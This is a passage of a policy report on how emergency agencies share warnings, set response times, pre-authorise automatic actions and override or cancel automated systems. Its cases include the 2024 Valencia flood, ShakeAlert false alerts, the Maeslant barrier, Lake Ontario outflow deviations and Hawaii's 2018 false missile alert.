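The ministry's log shows no acknowledgement for the Poyo, although other messages that evening did get an answer. The river authority declared at 18:05 that the Forata dam was in danger, and two officials in the ministry's dam-safety division had confirmed receipt by 18:30 and copied in the Generalitat's emergency room.

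Phone calls can also fail. According to the log, staff at AEMET and the Generalitat couldn't hear each other in several morning calls. At 16:13 and 16:14 the Generalitat rang AEMET while the forecaster was on another call, and the forecaster rang back nine minutes later. At 18:09 and 18:10 AEMET tried two different numbers to report that the red warning would last two hours longer, but nobody answered or called back. An agency that requires acknowledgement therefore also needs a time limit for receiving it and a next person to contact if none arrives.

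Failure to share information also caused trouble within the emergency service. After the midday alert, the emergency centre asked the provincial fire service to send forest firefighters to watch the level of the Poyo, but they left during the afternoon. Blay Soler, who liaised between the forest firefighters and the centre, testified that he knew they were leaving. He also testified that the fire service wrote nothing in the shared incident log because of its workload, so he couldn't follow what the crews were doing. Levante-EMV's *El técnico de enlace entre los bomberos forestales y Emergencias declara* (2026) also reports that two colleagues he thought might have told him about the departure denied it.

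In Europa Press' *Dos técnicos de Protección Civil reiteran a la jueza de la dana*, two technicians at the centre also testify that they never learned of the withdrawal. One accepts that the fire service had the power to withdraw its crews, but thinks it should have consulted the centre, which had requested them. Consulting first is a reasonable rule for any agency that monitors something on another's behalf. If people believe that firefighters are still watching the ravine, they'll take the absence of a report as good news.

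### Who could send the phone alert?

One of the technicians testified that the Generalitat's staff first discussed a phone alert because they were worried about the Forata dam. They later decided that the dam was in less trouble than they had feared and sent the message that people received at 20:11. The technician said his colleagues were overwhelmed and that instructions came from Jorge Suárez, the deputy director of emergencies.

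According to Suárez's testimony, reported in *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón* (Ballester, 2026), officials also delayed the message by arguing about whether to tell people to stay indoors and by changing words that seemed too Catalan. The instruction to stay indoors mattered because it can save someone on an upper floor but kill someone in a basement. The wording changes could have waited for a second message, or the Generalitat could have settled the wording months earlier with a template.

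People also disagree about who had to approve the alert. Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister responsible for emergencies, has defended herself partly by saying the message was a matter for technicians. The judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, rejects that defence because videos of the committee's meeting show Pradas giving instructions about what to include and saying she must see the next message before anyone sends it. This is the judge's assessment during an investigation, not a trial verdict.

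Either arrangement could work if everybody knew about it beforehand. A technician with clear authority could have sent a short alert as soon as the danger was known. If the minister had to approve it, staff could have given her a draft and asked for a decision. Warnings take longer when it is unclear who decides, because technicians may wait for approval they don't need while the minister waits for a proposal.

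Authority over alerts was also a problem in the Eaton fire, which began in the hills above Altadena, California, on the evening of January 7, 2025. Residents of the town's eastern side received evacuation orders that evening. On the western side, where nearly all of the fire's 19 deaths occurred, the first orders came at about 3:25 the next morning. The county's fire and sheriff's departments decided which areas to evacuate, while its Office of Emergency Management sent the alerts. In September 2025, the county published a review it had commissioned from the consultancy McChrystal Group. The review found staff shortages, as well as outdated and unclear policies on who was responsible for evacuation decisions and warnings.

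In Valencia the information came from a national body's gauge, whereas in Altadena the fire was moving through streets where emergency crews were working. Evidently, even having crews at the scene isn't enough to get a warning out if one office makes the decision, another issues the alert, and the rules connecting them are unclear.

### Two accounts of who had to warn

The central government holds that river authorities are responsible for measurement and leave public warnings to civil protection authorities. MITECO argues that the river authority has no power to issue public alerts, and that the Generalitat had to assess what the flow and the forecasts meant for people and then decide whom to warn.

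The Generalitat replies that it couldn't assess a danger that nobody had reported. It says it received no flow update on the Poyo between 16:13 and 18:43, and that even then the river authority didn't mention any "dangerous consequences" (Finch, 2024). It also rejects the idea that its staff should have worked out the flow from a rain gauge in Chiva.

MITECO seems to be right about the formal division of powers, which matches what the emergency centre did at midday. But the river authority could have telephoned the centre without having the power to alert the public, so lacking that power doesn't explain why the operator's e-mail came 73 minutes after the Poyo had returned to its midday level.

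The Generalitat's complaint about that gap is fair, but it doesn't explain the 88 minutes that followed the e-mail. The rain notices also weaken the complaint. Seven had gone out for Chiva and the Poyo between 16:26 and the e-mail, the seventh recording 75 mm at Chiva in an hour, and two more followed before the phone alert. Rain notices don't measure flow, and the SAIH operator testified that she could foresee the water reaching the ravine but not how long it would take. Still, so many notices were a good reason to ring the river authority and ask. Polo remembered only some morning calls from the emergency centre to the SAIH.

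Even the regional parliament's report, which largely supports the Generalitat, accepts part of this. According to EFE's *El PP y Vox certifican en solitario el cierre de la comisión* (2026), the report criticizes the weather and river information that the Generalitat received, but also finds that the Generalitat showed "a lack of direction" in demanding and checking up-to-date figures from the river authority. The conservative People's Party (PP) and the far-right Vox approved the report in committee without the other parties. The full parliament approved it in June 2026, according to Qué!'s *PP y Vox aprueban en las Cortes Valencianas un dictamen* (2026). Opposition parties regard it as a cover-up.

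### The investigations and what has changed

No court has yet decided who was responsible. Ruiz Tobarra is investigating Pradas and her former deputy, Emilio Argüeso, for causing deaths and injuries through negligence, and has extended the investigation to April 30, 2027. By late October 2026, 690 people had appeared before her, according to Europa Press, and she was still adding evidence a month later. *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that she sees clear signs that the deaths in La Torre, a district of Valencia city, were avoidable.

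In February, *La jueza de la dana de Valencia pide al TSJCV que investigue* (Ballester, 2026) reported that the judge had also asked the region's high court to investigate Mazón. The court refused because it thought the request rested on "conjectures and suspicions". Mazón has since joined the case with a lawyer, which lets him follow the evidence.

The national parliament's inquiries won't settle the question either. Europa Press' *Las investigaciones del Congreso sobre la dana, las 'cloacas', el apagón* (2026) reports that the lower house's inquiry lapsed without conclusions when parliament was dissolved for an early election. The Senate's inquiry also ended without conclusions, according to EFE (2026). Members of several parties told EFE that the hearings had at least helped establish the order of events, though they still disagreed about whom to blame.

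Working habits have changed faster than the law. The SAIH operator testified that the emergency centre now often telephones the river authority during alerts, which it didn't do before. Núñez testified that since the flood the Generalitat has gone back to managing every emergency in advance, with meetings before the rain arrives. Both changes address real faults, but they are practices described by two witnesses, not published rules. The 2015 advice to confirm receipt by telephone was in writing, and even so, according to the operator, a manager ended it with a spoken instruction.

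## How fast must an agency answer, and what follows if it does not?

The river authority in Valencia took its usual 25 minutes to check and send the reading from the Poyo ravine, which overflowed about halfway through that time. Whether 25 minutes is fast enough depends on how soon the water arrives, so an agency can't set a response time from its own workload alone.

### Working backwards from the flood

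The warning time runs from the alert to the harm. It has to cover checking the alert, making the decision, getting any consent the decision needs, and acting.

In the river example, suppose that checking the forecast takes 20 minutes, the dam authority's decision 40, the regulator's consent 60, and the release 180. That adds up to five hours. If the model expects the flood to reach the town at 04:00 on Saturday, each step has a latest starting time:

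| Step | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Someone checks the forecast | 20 minutes | 23:00 on Friday |
| The dam authority decides | 40 minutes | 23:20 |
| The regulator considers consent | 60 minutes | 00:00 |
| The dam releases water | 180 minutes | 01:00 |

An alert at 22:00 gives six hours' warning and leaves an hour spare. An alert at midnight gives four hours, and checking, deciding and releasing take all of that time, leaving none to speak to the regulator.

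The dam authority could save time by calling the regulator as soon as someone has checked the forecast, so that both agencies consider the release at the same time. The total would fall to 260 minutes, still 20 more than a four-hour warning allows. With that much warning, the regulator must therefore have consented in advance, and the process would still take the full 240 minutes. If the dam authority had also approved such releases in advance, checking and releasing would take 200 minutes, leaving 40 in reserve.

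An answer within an hour is fast enough only when the warning is long, even if the regulator's duty officer has just woken up. Sometimes a rule fixes the total time available. North American grid operators, for example, have at most 30 minutes to correct the most dangerous breaches of operating limits.

The dam authority could also ask for earlier alerts, but earlier forecasts are usually less certain and would lead to more needless releases. If the regulator could answer in 15 minutes instead of 60, the dam authority could wait 45 minutes longer and decide with a newer forecast, which can protect both the fish and the town.

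A response-time commitment works best with separate times for acknowledging and deciding. Suppose the regulator promises to acknowledge a request within five minutes and decide within 60. If no acknowledgement arrives in five minutes, the dam authority knows it has to find someone else, with 55 minutes remaining.

### Why answers come late

As on the road corridors, delay becomes more likely with each agency that must answer. If three agencies each answer on time in 90% of cases, independently of one another, all three will be on time in 73% of cases. To raise that figure to 95%, each agency would have to answer on time in about 98% of cases.

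These rates also change with the weather, and an agency's yearly average mostly reflects quiet nights. If a storm reduced each agency's rate to 70%, all three would answer in time in only 34% of cases, still assuming independence.

Delays also build up inside a single office. Suppose one officer can clear ten alerts an hour. The simplest queueing model assumes that alerts arrive at random at a steady average rate, and that handling times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution) around an average of six minutes. The officer takes alerts in order, drops none of them, and works this way long enough for the averages to settle. If *s* is the number of alerts the officer can clear in an hour and *a* is the number that arrive, the average time in hours from an alert's arrival to its clearance is

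*T* = 1 / (*s* − *a*)

At five alerts an hour, the delay is 12 minutes. It rises to 30 minutes at eight alerts an hour and to an hour at nine. If ten or more arrive every hour, the queue and the delays keep growing.

A manager could easily overestimate the spare capacity at eight alerts an hour, because the officer is still free 20% of the time. The average delay also doesn't show how long the worst delays are. In this model, the share of alerts that take longer than *t* hours is exp(−(*s* − *a*)*t*). The river example allows 20 minutes for checking, a limit that about 19% of alerts would miss at five an hour and 51% at eight. To clear 95% of alerts within 20 minutes, the officer could take only about one an hour.

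At eight alerts an hour, a second officer who works at the same speed and shares the queue would cut the average delay from 30 minutes to about seven. Sorting alerts by urgency would also help, because an officer could respond to floods before gauge faults, which can wait.

Real alerts arrive in bursts, which the model does not account for. If 15 alerts an hour arrived for two hours, about ten would be waiting at the end, and the next would wait roughly an hour before anyone looked at it. Agencies should therefore staff for the busiest hours covered by their promised response times.

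### What should happen if nobody answers?

An agency will sometimes fail to answer in time, however well it staffs its control room. The agencies therefore need a default for these cases, which can be to hold, to act or to escalate the matter.

| Default | When it is safer | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | Acting could do serious or permanent harm, and waiting costs little | One sleeping official blocks an urgent action |
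| **Act** | Delay could cost lives, and the action is limited or easy to reverse | A false alert does real harm before anyone has looked at it |
| **Pass upward** | There is time to reach someone else with the authority and knowledge to decide | Time runs out while staff try one telephone after another |

The cost-loss rule can help agencies choose between holding and acting when the regulator doesn't answer. The regulator's threshold in the river example was 40%. If the forecast is 30%, holding is what it would have chosen anyway. At 60%, a release costs $1.6 million and avoids $2.4 million of damage on average, so acting is better. The default can therefore depend on the forecast, but only if the regulator has agreed to this beforehand. Otherwise the dam authority would be releasing water without the consent the law requires.

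Defaults also affect how officials behave. A regulator that dislikes releases can block one without putting a refusal in writing if silence counts as a no, while an official who fears blame for dead fish can let the deadline pass if silence counts as permission. Recording every missed answer as a failure to respond, and naming the office that missed it, would make both tactics less attractive.

An unstaffed lock in Maassluis, a town on the shipping channel between Rotterdam and the sea, has a working escalation procedure (van der Linden, 2021, *Actieplan hoogwater buitendijks gebied Maassluis*). The lock's gates normally stand open but must be shut by the time the water reaches 1.5 metres above NAP, the Dutch reference level, close to average sea level. At 1.3 metres, an automatic monitor pages the lock-keeper on duty and alerts the water board official who manages water levels. If the keeper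 doesn't ring from the lock within 15 minutes, the longest the drive should take, the official sends a second keeper. If the second doesn't report either, a reserve keeper goes.

The page goes out when the water is 15 centimetres below 1.45 metres, the level at which keepers close the gates. If each keeper has 15 minutes, three attempts take 45 minutes, so the third would arrive in time only if the water rose no faster than 20 centimetres an hour. The keepers also check the forecast every day, so a fast rise shouldn't normally surprise them. But agencies that copy the arrangement need to check that the whole chain of calls fits within the warning time, and decide what happens if the last person doesn't answer.

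The lock is also simpler than the river example because one water board employs everyone in the chain, and any of the keepers can shut the gates. When several agencies are involved, an unanswered request should normally go to someone more senior in the agency that holds the decision right. If the regulator's duty officer does not answer, the next call should go to the regulator's director. The dam authority's director may be easier to reach but cannot consent on the regulator's behalf.

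### Deciding before the storm

With four hours' warning, none of these defaults gives the regulator time to think, so it needs to have authorised some releases in advance. It could limit their size, exclude the spawning season, and require that the forecast is above 40%, the regulator's own threshold, and that less than five hours remain. The five-hour condition limits the permission to nights when there is no time to ask the regulator.

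Pre-authorisation is safer than an agreement to act if the regulator does not answer, because the regulator has already considered this kind of release and accepted it. The gates may open at the same moment under either arrangement, but under the second the regulator may never have considered such a release.

A program also has to be able to test the conditions. It can compare a forecast with a 40% threshold or check the date, but it can't judge whether "the harm to fish is acceptable". If the agencies can agree only on wording like that, they haven't yet agreed on an action the system could take by itself.

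Two large systems already act without live approval. One has only seconds in which to act, while the other usually has hours.

### ShakeAlert and the missing earthquake

ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system for California, Oregon and Washington, detects earthquakes after they begin and sends messages that can reach people before the strongest shaking does. Its main calculations use seismological methods, not a learned model.

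The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) operates ShakeAlert. It estimates an earthquake's location, size and shaking, and sends messages to licensed operators. These organisations deliver alerts to people and trigger automatic actions that protect infrastructure, according to Oregon Hazards Lab's *ShakeAlert Licensed Operators*. USGS's *Alert Thresholds for ShakeAlert* explains that public and private channels, rather than the USGS itself, deliver the public alerts. These channels include Wireless Emergency Alerts, the federal system for sending urgent messages to phones.

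A railway could use earthquake alerts to slow its trains automatically. A train that is travelling at 70 mph and loses 3 mph every second when it brakes needs 15 seconds to slow to 25 mph. If strong shaking is 20 seconds away, a controller would have five seconds to read the alert, judge it and give the order, so the railway has to make the decision beforehand. Slowing is a good candidate for pre-authorisation because a false alert would delay passengers by only a few minutes.

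The USGS sets minimum thresholds for alerts. In June 2021, Cal OES's *FAQ How to Become a Technical Partner* listed a minimum magnitude of 5.0 for Wireless Emergency Alerts and 4.5 for phone apps. The shaking expected at the phone's location also had to reach level IV (light) on the Modified Mercalli Intensity scale for the emergency alerts and III (weak) for apps. Organisations that deliver alerts could set higher thresholds but not lower ones. ShakeAlert's *Alert Delivery Thresholds* warns that some delivery methods may not activate for a given earthquake, so two people in the same room can get different warnings.

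These thresholds are deliberately below the level of shaking from which people need protection. *How low should we alert* points out that ShakeAlert's method for drawing the alert area doesn't account for variation in shaking from place to place. If the system alerted only places where it predicted dangerous shaking, it would miss some that needed a warning, even when it had estimated the earthquake correctly. A lower threshold reaches more of those places but also alerts more people who feel little shaking.

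In June 2026, ShakeAlert at first overestimated a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, and phones went off around Reno, more than 180 miles away. *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026) quotes Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, as saying she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered. Between October 2019 and September 2023, ShakeAlert issued 41 public alerts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more and missed 12 earthquakes in that range, according to the Congressional Research Service.

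At 8:06 a.m. on December 4, 2025, the system made a different sort of mistake, and phones warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had never happened. The alert reached people in the San Francisco Bay Area, over 200 miles away. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED it was the first "through and through" false alert caused by something out in the field. (In October 2023, people had received a drill message at 3:19 a.m. instead of 10:19, which the USGS blamed on a mix-up over time zones.)

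A preliminary USGS analysis (2026) found that the system had misread data from five seismometers. Three stations produced false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise. Software safeguards failed to stop these signals from causing an alert.

Three of the five stations shared a fault, so the five together were weaker evidence than they appear. If each of the three had a one-in-1,000 chance of a false reading at a given moment, and these errors were independent, the chance of all three being wrong at once would be one in a billion. But when a single communications fault can affect all three, that chance can be about as high as the chance of the fault itself. An agency that requires several sensors to agree before a system acts should therefore check whether they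 share a cable, a power supply or a data centre.

A person looking at the readings might have noticed something odd, but in a real earthquake, waiting for that person would have used up the warning time. The USGS is instead changing how the software recognises false triggers, while still requiring very fast detection.

SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) reports that several more false detections, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8, followed in March. They set off no phone alarms, probably because all were well below the public alert thresholds.

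In December the USGS cancelled the alert quickly, and by 8:20 it had deleted the earthquake from its website, according to KFI AM 640's *USGS Shares False Report On 5.9-Magnitude Earthquake In US* (2025). A railway that slows trains automatically also has to decide whether a cancellation lets them speed up again at once or only after a controller has checked the track. After a false alert, waiting for the controller adds only a little more delay. But if someone cancelled a real alert by mistake, the controller might be the only person able to notice.

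### The Maeslant barrier and its nineteen hours

Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch national agency for roads and waterways, operates the Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam and the surrounding land from storm surges. Its two floating gates swing across the shipping channel near Hoek van Holland and sink to the bottom. According to Rijkswaterstaat's *Maeslant Barrier*, the barrier closes automatically when the forecast water level exceeds 3.0 metres above NAP (the Dutch reference level) at Rotterdam or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht.

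A program called BOS (from the Dutch for "decision and support system") makes that decision and forecasts the water level every ten minutes. It follows rules that engineers wrote, not a learned model. Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans evaluated the use of formal methods (mathematical specifications of what a program must do) in its development.

Closing the barrier protects the city but blocks its port, and officials weighed these aims before the barrier came into use. The Staatscourant (1997), the Dutch official gazette, required the closing rules to limit disruption to shipping as much as possible. Designers originally assumed the barrier would close at a level of at least 3.2 metres at Rotterdam, about once in ten years at most. By 1997 it was clear that it could also close for lower forecasts, though not below 2.8 metres in a storm. The 3.0-metre rule therefore takes account of both shipping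 and flood risk, so nobody has to weigh them again during a storm.

People usually have time to make the decision, so speed doesn't explain why a computer makes it. CGI (2017), the company that maintains BOS, gives reliability as the reason. It claims that people fail about once in 1,000 times and that the ministry considered this too often. A Dutch parliamentary paper (Officiële bekendmakingen) allows the barriers to fail at most once in 1,000 closures. If people made the decision and failed that often, their errors would use up the whole allowance, leaving none for pump or gate failures.

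CGI has an interest in this argument, and a single error rate for all human decisions is very crude. Several specialists who have watched a storm since the morning may do much better than one tired officer. CGI also admits that nobody could prove BOS's reliability by testing alone, because the tests would take 2,000 years. The company also relied on strict development methods and code inspections, so confidence in BOS depends partly on how it was built.

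The barrier first closed in 2007, but its first automatic closure at the normal level came only during Storm Pia on December 21, 2023. Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues (2024), in *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, give the times:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 01:00 | BOS pages the operational team |
| About 03:00 | The team is complete |
| 12:10 | The port receives a first warning |
| 16:30 | The port receives a request to stop shipping |
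| 18:30 | Signals at the barrier turn red |
| 20:10 | The gates move into the channel |
| About 21:30 | Both gates rest on the bottom |
| About 05:00 the next day | Ships can pass again |

The gates moved 19 hours after the first page, at exactly the time BOS had calculated during the night. The cheaper steps came first. Waking a team that turns out not to be needed costs little, but stopping ships can cost millions of euros, according to CGI, so ships were stopped only in the last two hours before the gates moved. The dam authority in the river example could likewise bring in staff and warn the regulator long before it had to open a gate.

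The port authority also has a deadline and must halt shipping within two hours of receiving the request. Neither van der Linden nor Zijderveld and colleagues describe a point at which the port can refuse. The closing rules already take its interests into account, and once the request arrives, its job is to clear the channel.

The official forecast for Rotterdam that morning was 3.00 metres, exactly the closing level. A committee could have argued about it for hours while shipping companies pressed for a delay.

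An automatic action can also make forecasts wrong for other agencies that rely on them. The national water centre forecasts levels as if the barrier will stay open, by agreement with the barrier's managers. It predicted 2.4 metres for Dordrecht, but the barrier closed and the water reached only 1.97 metres. A town that used the forecast could have prepared for a flood that the barrier was about to prevent. But forecasting levels as if the barrier will close would be dangerous if the gates failed. Zijderveld and colleagues report that the centre plans to discuss with managers and users whether to change the practice. Publishing both forecasts would be one solution.

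### People as the fallback

BOS makes the decision, but Rijkswaterstaat's operational team watches the closure and must step in if BOS seems about to make a wrong decision or stops working. The team didn't have to step in during Storm Pia. The early page makes this oversight possible, since the team needed two hours to assemble. ShakeAlert can't have a similar fallback, because the shaking would arrive before anyone could step in.

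The team also counts towards the barrier's legal reliability requirement. BOS decides when to close the barrier, but another system, BESW, operates the machinery. By 2023 an upgrade to BESW was late, which made a failure more likely. Rijkswaterstaat responded by paying for two extra team members during the storm seasons until April 2025, according to its contract notice, *Aankondiging van een wijziging meerjarig onderhoud van de stormvloedkeringen Maeslantkering en Hartelkering* (2023). The contract was worth about €25,000.

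People who only have to catch a machine's failures can improve reliability, even if they are too unreliable to make the decisions themselves. If the machine failed once in 1,000 closures and the team corrected nine out of ten of those failures, only one closure in 10,000 would fail. The team would have to notice the fault in time, still be able to move the gates by hand, and leave the machine alone when it was working properly.

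But extra staff don't repair the equipment. Rijkswaterstaat's *Marktconsultatiedocument* (2025) announces a plan to replace BESW before it reaches the end of its technical life in 2030. Rijkswaterstaat also acknowledges that BESW, designed in the late 1990s, doesn't meet current legal requirements for machine safety and cybersecurity, and is so hard to maintain that improvements don't get made.

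## Who may override or stop the system, and do overrides help?

At the Maeslant barrier, Rijkswaterstaat's team can take over from the computer because one agency runs both the gates and the software. In the river example, three agencies depend on a model that a fourth body runs. If the city emergency office stops trusting the model and has it switched off, the dam authority and the regulator also lose their forecast.

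### Four separate powers

"Stopping the system" can mean at least four things, and the same person shouldn't necessarily be able to do all of them.

| Power | In the river example | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Override one output | Reject a recommended release | The duty officer of the agency that decides on releases |
| Cancel a message already sent | Tell residents that a flood warning was wrong | Any qualified officer on shift at the agency that sent it |
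| Suspend the system or a function | Stop the model from opening gates by itself | Each agency for its own use, and the system operator for everyone |
| Authorise its return | Let the model open gates again | Each agency whose decisions the function affects |

An override normally changes one agency's decision, so that agency can override the system alone. It still has to tell the others, because the city's warning, for example, may assume a water release that the dam authority has just rejected.

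Deciding who may suspend the system is harder. An agency that distrusts the model can stop using it at once without taking it away from the others. Shutting it off for everyone is a bigger step, because an agency with no other forecast may be better off with a poor one than with none. The forecasting office should therefore hold the power to shut it off, and should give the other agencies notice so they can arrange a substitute, such as a hydrologist available by phone.

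If the model is opening gates when it shouldn't, the dam authority should be able to suspend automatic opening immediately, without waiting for notice, while the forecasts keep running. This is impossible if the software can only be turned on or off as a whole, so agencies have to ask for separate switches for gate control and forecasting when they buy or build the system.

Agencies can take longer to authorise a restart than to suspend the system, since the danger has usually passed. The forecasting office can confirm that it has repaired the model, but the dam authority should decide whether to let the model control the dam's gates again.

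The Nextgov commentary *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* argues that someone in each agency should be able to halt or narrow a system's use without first going through legal, procurement, technical and managerial reviews. It also argues that contracts should guarantee access to logs, notice of changes, and rights to intervene. An agency that uses another body's system may have no contract with the supplier, in which case it would have to get these rights from the system operator.

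### When the Lake Ontario board may depart from the plan

One of the clearest written rules on overrides applies to Lake Ontario. The lake drains into the St. Lawrence River, where the Moses-Saunders Power Dam, between Ontario and New York, controls most of the outflow. The International Joint Commission, which Canada and the United States created to manage the waters they share, regulates the outflow under *Plan 2014*. The Government of Canada expected the plan to let water levels vary more naturally than earlier orders had (*Lake Ontario-St. Lawrence River regulation plan (Plan 2014)*, 2016).

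The plan's release rules are an algorithm that people wrote, not a learned model. They produce one release figure a week:

1. The calculation uses observed and forecast water and ice conditions.
2. At ordinary levels, a formula known as the rule curve sets the release. It starts from the flow that the river would have carried at that lake level before the dam, and adjusts it for wetter or drier conditions.
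3. Near the extremes, one of five limits can replace the result. The Flood Limit, for example, balances high water above and below the dam. Quinte News explains that while the lake is below 75.30 metres, outflows can rise until Lake St. Louis, near Montreal, reaches its flood alert level of 22.10 metres.

A six-member board oversees the releases. The International Joint Commission's *Directive on Operational Adjustments, Deviations and Extreme Conditions* sets out when the board may change the calculated figure:

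| Change | When | Who can approve it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational adjustment | The week's forecast proves wrong | The board or its representatives | Nothing, because the plan allows for it |
| Minor deviation | Someone on the river has a short-term need, such as a ship in low water | The board, or its representatives within set limits | The board reverses the effect as soon as conditions permit |
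| Major deviation | The lake reaches an extreme high or low level | The board | The commission approves the return to the plan |
| Emergency deviation | Lives or the dam itself are in danger | The board's representatives, immediately | They report to the board, which reports to the commission |

Minor deviations may not change the lake's level by more than 2 centimetres in total without the commission's approval. Across the lake's roughly 19,000 square kilometres, 2 centimetres is about 380 million cubic metres of water. In autumn 2024 the board made three such deviations, which together left the lake half a centimetre higher, according to Hometown TV12.

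The directive sets a high and a low trigger level for major deviations for each quarter of a month, so a level that is unusual in January can be normal in June. Above the high trigger, the board must give "all possible relief" to shoreline owners upstream and downstream. Below the low trigger, it must help water intakes, shipping and power stations. Only the lake's level counts, so a flood at Montreal doesn't trigger a major deviation. Until the lake reaches a trigger, the board has to follow the plan, even if one group presses it hard to do otherwise.

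The board used the low trigger in 2021. Quinte News reports that the board reduced outflows from May 29 to July 16, when the lake rose back above the trigger, and that this kept an extra 4 centimetres of water in the lake.

### The floods of 2017 and 2019

The high trigger was much harder to apply. Plan 2014 had been in force for only a few months when heavy rain raised the lake and the river to record levels in spring 2017. The board said in Cornwall Seaway News that it was releasing water from a flooding lake into a flooded river. More outflow would have helped people around the lake but harmed people downstream. The board maintains that outflows would have been very similar under the old plan.

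The floods returned in 2019 and broke the records set two years earlier. The GLAM Committee, which the commission created to review the plan, reports in its *Expedited Review of Plan 2014, Phase 1* (2021) that the board departed from the plan almost half the time from 2017 to the end of 2020. In the summer of 2017, once the lake had begun to fall, the board removed an extra 15 centimetres of water.

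Those 15 centimetres benefited people around the lake, but they don't show that the deviations helped overall, because faster flows can stop ships and flood land downstream. The committee found that no plan could have prevented flooding with so much water arriving, and that levels would have been higher without the dam and the plan.

The written condition also turned out to be too narrow. As the lake fell in late 2019, the board was about to lose its power to deviate just when it wanted to make room for another wet spring. Westside News' *Flexibility in setting Lake Ontario outflows to continue* reports that the commission extended the power until June 2020, even if the lake dropped below the trigger. I think this was a good way to handle an inadequate rule, because the commission changed it openly and with an end date, without leaving the board to stretch its own powers.

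Some people accused the board of deviating too much to help one group, and others of deviating too little. Board members told the committee that their decisions had been reasonable given what they knew. The board had a clear right to override, but members said they had known too little about how each option would affect different places and groups. The committee therefore built a decision support tool that estimates effects such as how many buildings a proposed release would flood and how much cargo it would delay. The board still makes the decision.

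### Hawaii took 38 minutes to correct a false alert

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, during a drill, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across the state.

The alert travelled through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System, a shared system that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs. It passes on messages without AI. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018) counts 1,030 federal, state and local authorities that could use it. Each authority decides on its own alerts, and FEMA staff can't tell whether an alert is a mistake.

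*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the preliminary findings of the FCC, the federal communications regulator. A drill took place at a change of shift, and the incoming supervisor didn't realise that it involved his or her staff. A recorded message began and ended with the word "exercise", repeated three times, but wrongly included "this is not a drill". An officer then chose the live alert from a menu that also contained the test alert. The confirmation prompt had the same wording for live alerts and tests, and nobody else had to approve the message. The officer later claimed to have believed that the threat was real, but the others on duty understood that it was an exercise.

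| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The alert goes out |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, and the room learns that the alert is public |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat |
| 8:26 | A call to FEMA goes unanswered |
| 8:30 | A second call gets through, and within 45 seconds everyone agrees on the type of message |
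| 8:31 | An official starts to write the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones, televisions and radios |

The 8:12 cancellation stopped the alert from reaching phones that had been off or out of range. It couldn't recall the alert from phones that had already received it, and it didn't send them a new message. Cancelling a public warning therefore requires both stopping the old message and sending a correction, but Hawaii had prepared only to stop the message.

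The agency knew about the mistake within two minutes, so working out what had happened caused very little of the delay. Stopping the alert took five minutes. Staff spent the next 14 minutes mainly telephoning officials and broadcasters and posting online. Choosing a type of message and reaching FEMA took five more, and writing and sending the correction took the last 14.

*False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, the state's own inquiry, found that the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency wrongly believed it had to consult FEMA (Oliveira, 2018). The agency's staff, however, told federal inspectors that they knew they didn't need permission but wanted advice because the first alert had been so serious. Yet on the day of the alert, the agency announced that it had sent the correction after "getting authorization" from FEMA (Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, 2018).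 The calls took only about five minutes, but a belief that FEMA had to be involved may also have discouraged staff from starting sooner.

A ready-made correction would have saved more time. Staff had practised the missile checklist 26 times, but it had no step for a false alert. Another branch of the agency had already noticed that the checklist needed an all-clear message, and Oliveira concluded that such a message would have prevented the delay.

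When a supervisor ordered the alert cancelled, the officer who had sent it did nothing, so a colleague took over the mouse and cancelled it. Everyone qualified on the shift should therefore have the power to cancel an alert, because the person who sent it by mistake may be too shocked to correct the error or may still believe that the threat is real.

### What the federal investigators recommended

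The FCC found in its final report, quoted in NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told senators that the FCC would recommend a second person's approval for alerts affecting many people, separate software environments for tests and live messages, and written procedures for false alerts. Corrections should go out over the same channels as the original alert. A Facebook post is a poor substitute because people sheltering from a missile may have no reason to check it.

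A second approval could also slow a correction, but an all-clear sent too hastily during a real attack could bring people out of their shelters. In Hawaii, the U.S. Pacific Command confirmed by phone at 8:10 that there had been no launch. With a prepared message, the agency could have sent the correction right after that call, about 35 minutes sooner than it did.

The Inspector General also found that FEMA didn't require the commercial software used by alerting authorities to have a cancel function. The city of Monterey Park, California, had full authority over its own alerts, but when it accidentally sent a live message instead of a test, its software couldn't cancel the message. FEMA agreed to include such functions in its agreements with alerting authorities. An operator that has no say over individual messages can still determine what its users can do about their mistakes.

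### How accurate do overrides have to be?

Giving people the power to override is worthwhile only if they use it well. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no recommendations and is right in a share *r* of cases. Staff override a share *g* of its wrong recommendations, which corrects them, and a share *b* of its right ones, which creates new errors. The change in the share of correct decisions is

(1 − *r*) × *g* − *r* × *b*

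This is positive only when *g* / *b* is greater than *r* / (1 − *r*). If the system is right 90% of the time, staff must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, and if it is right 99% of the time, more than 99 times as likely.

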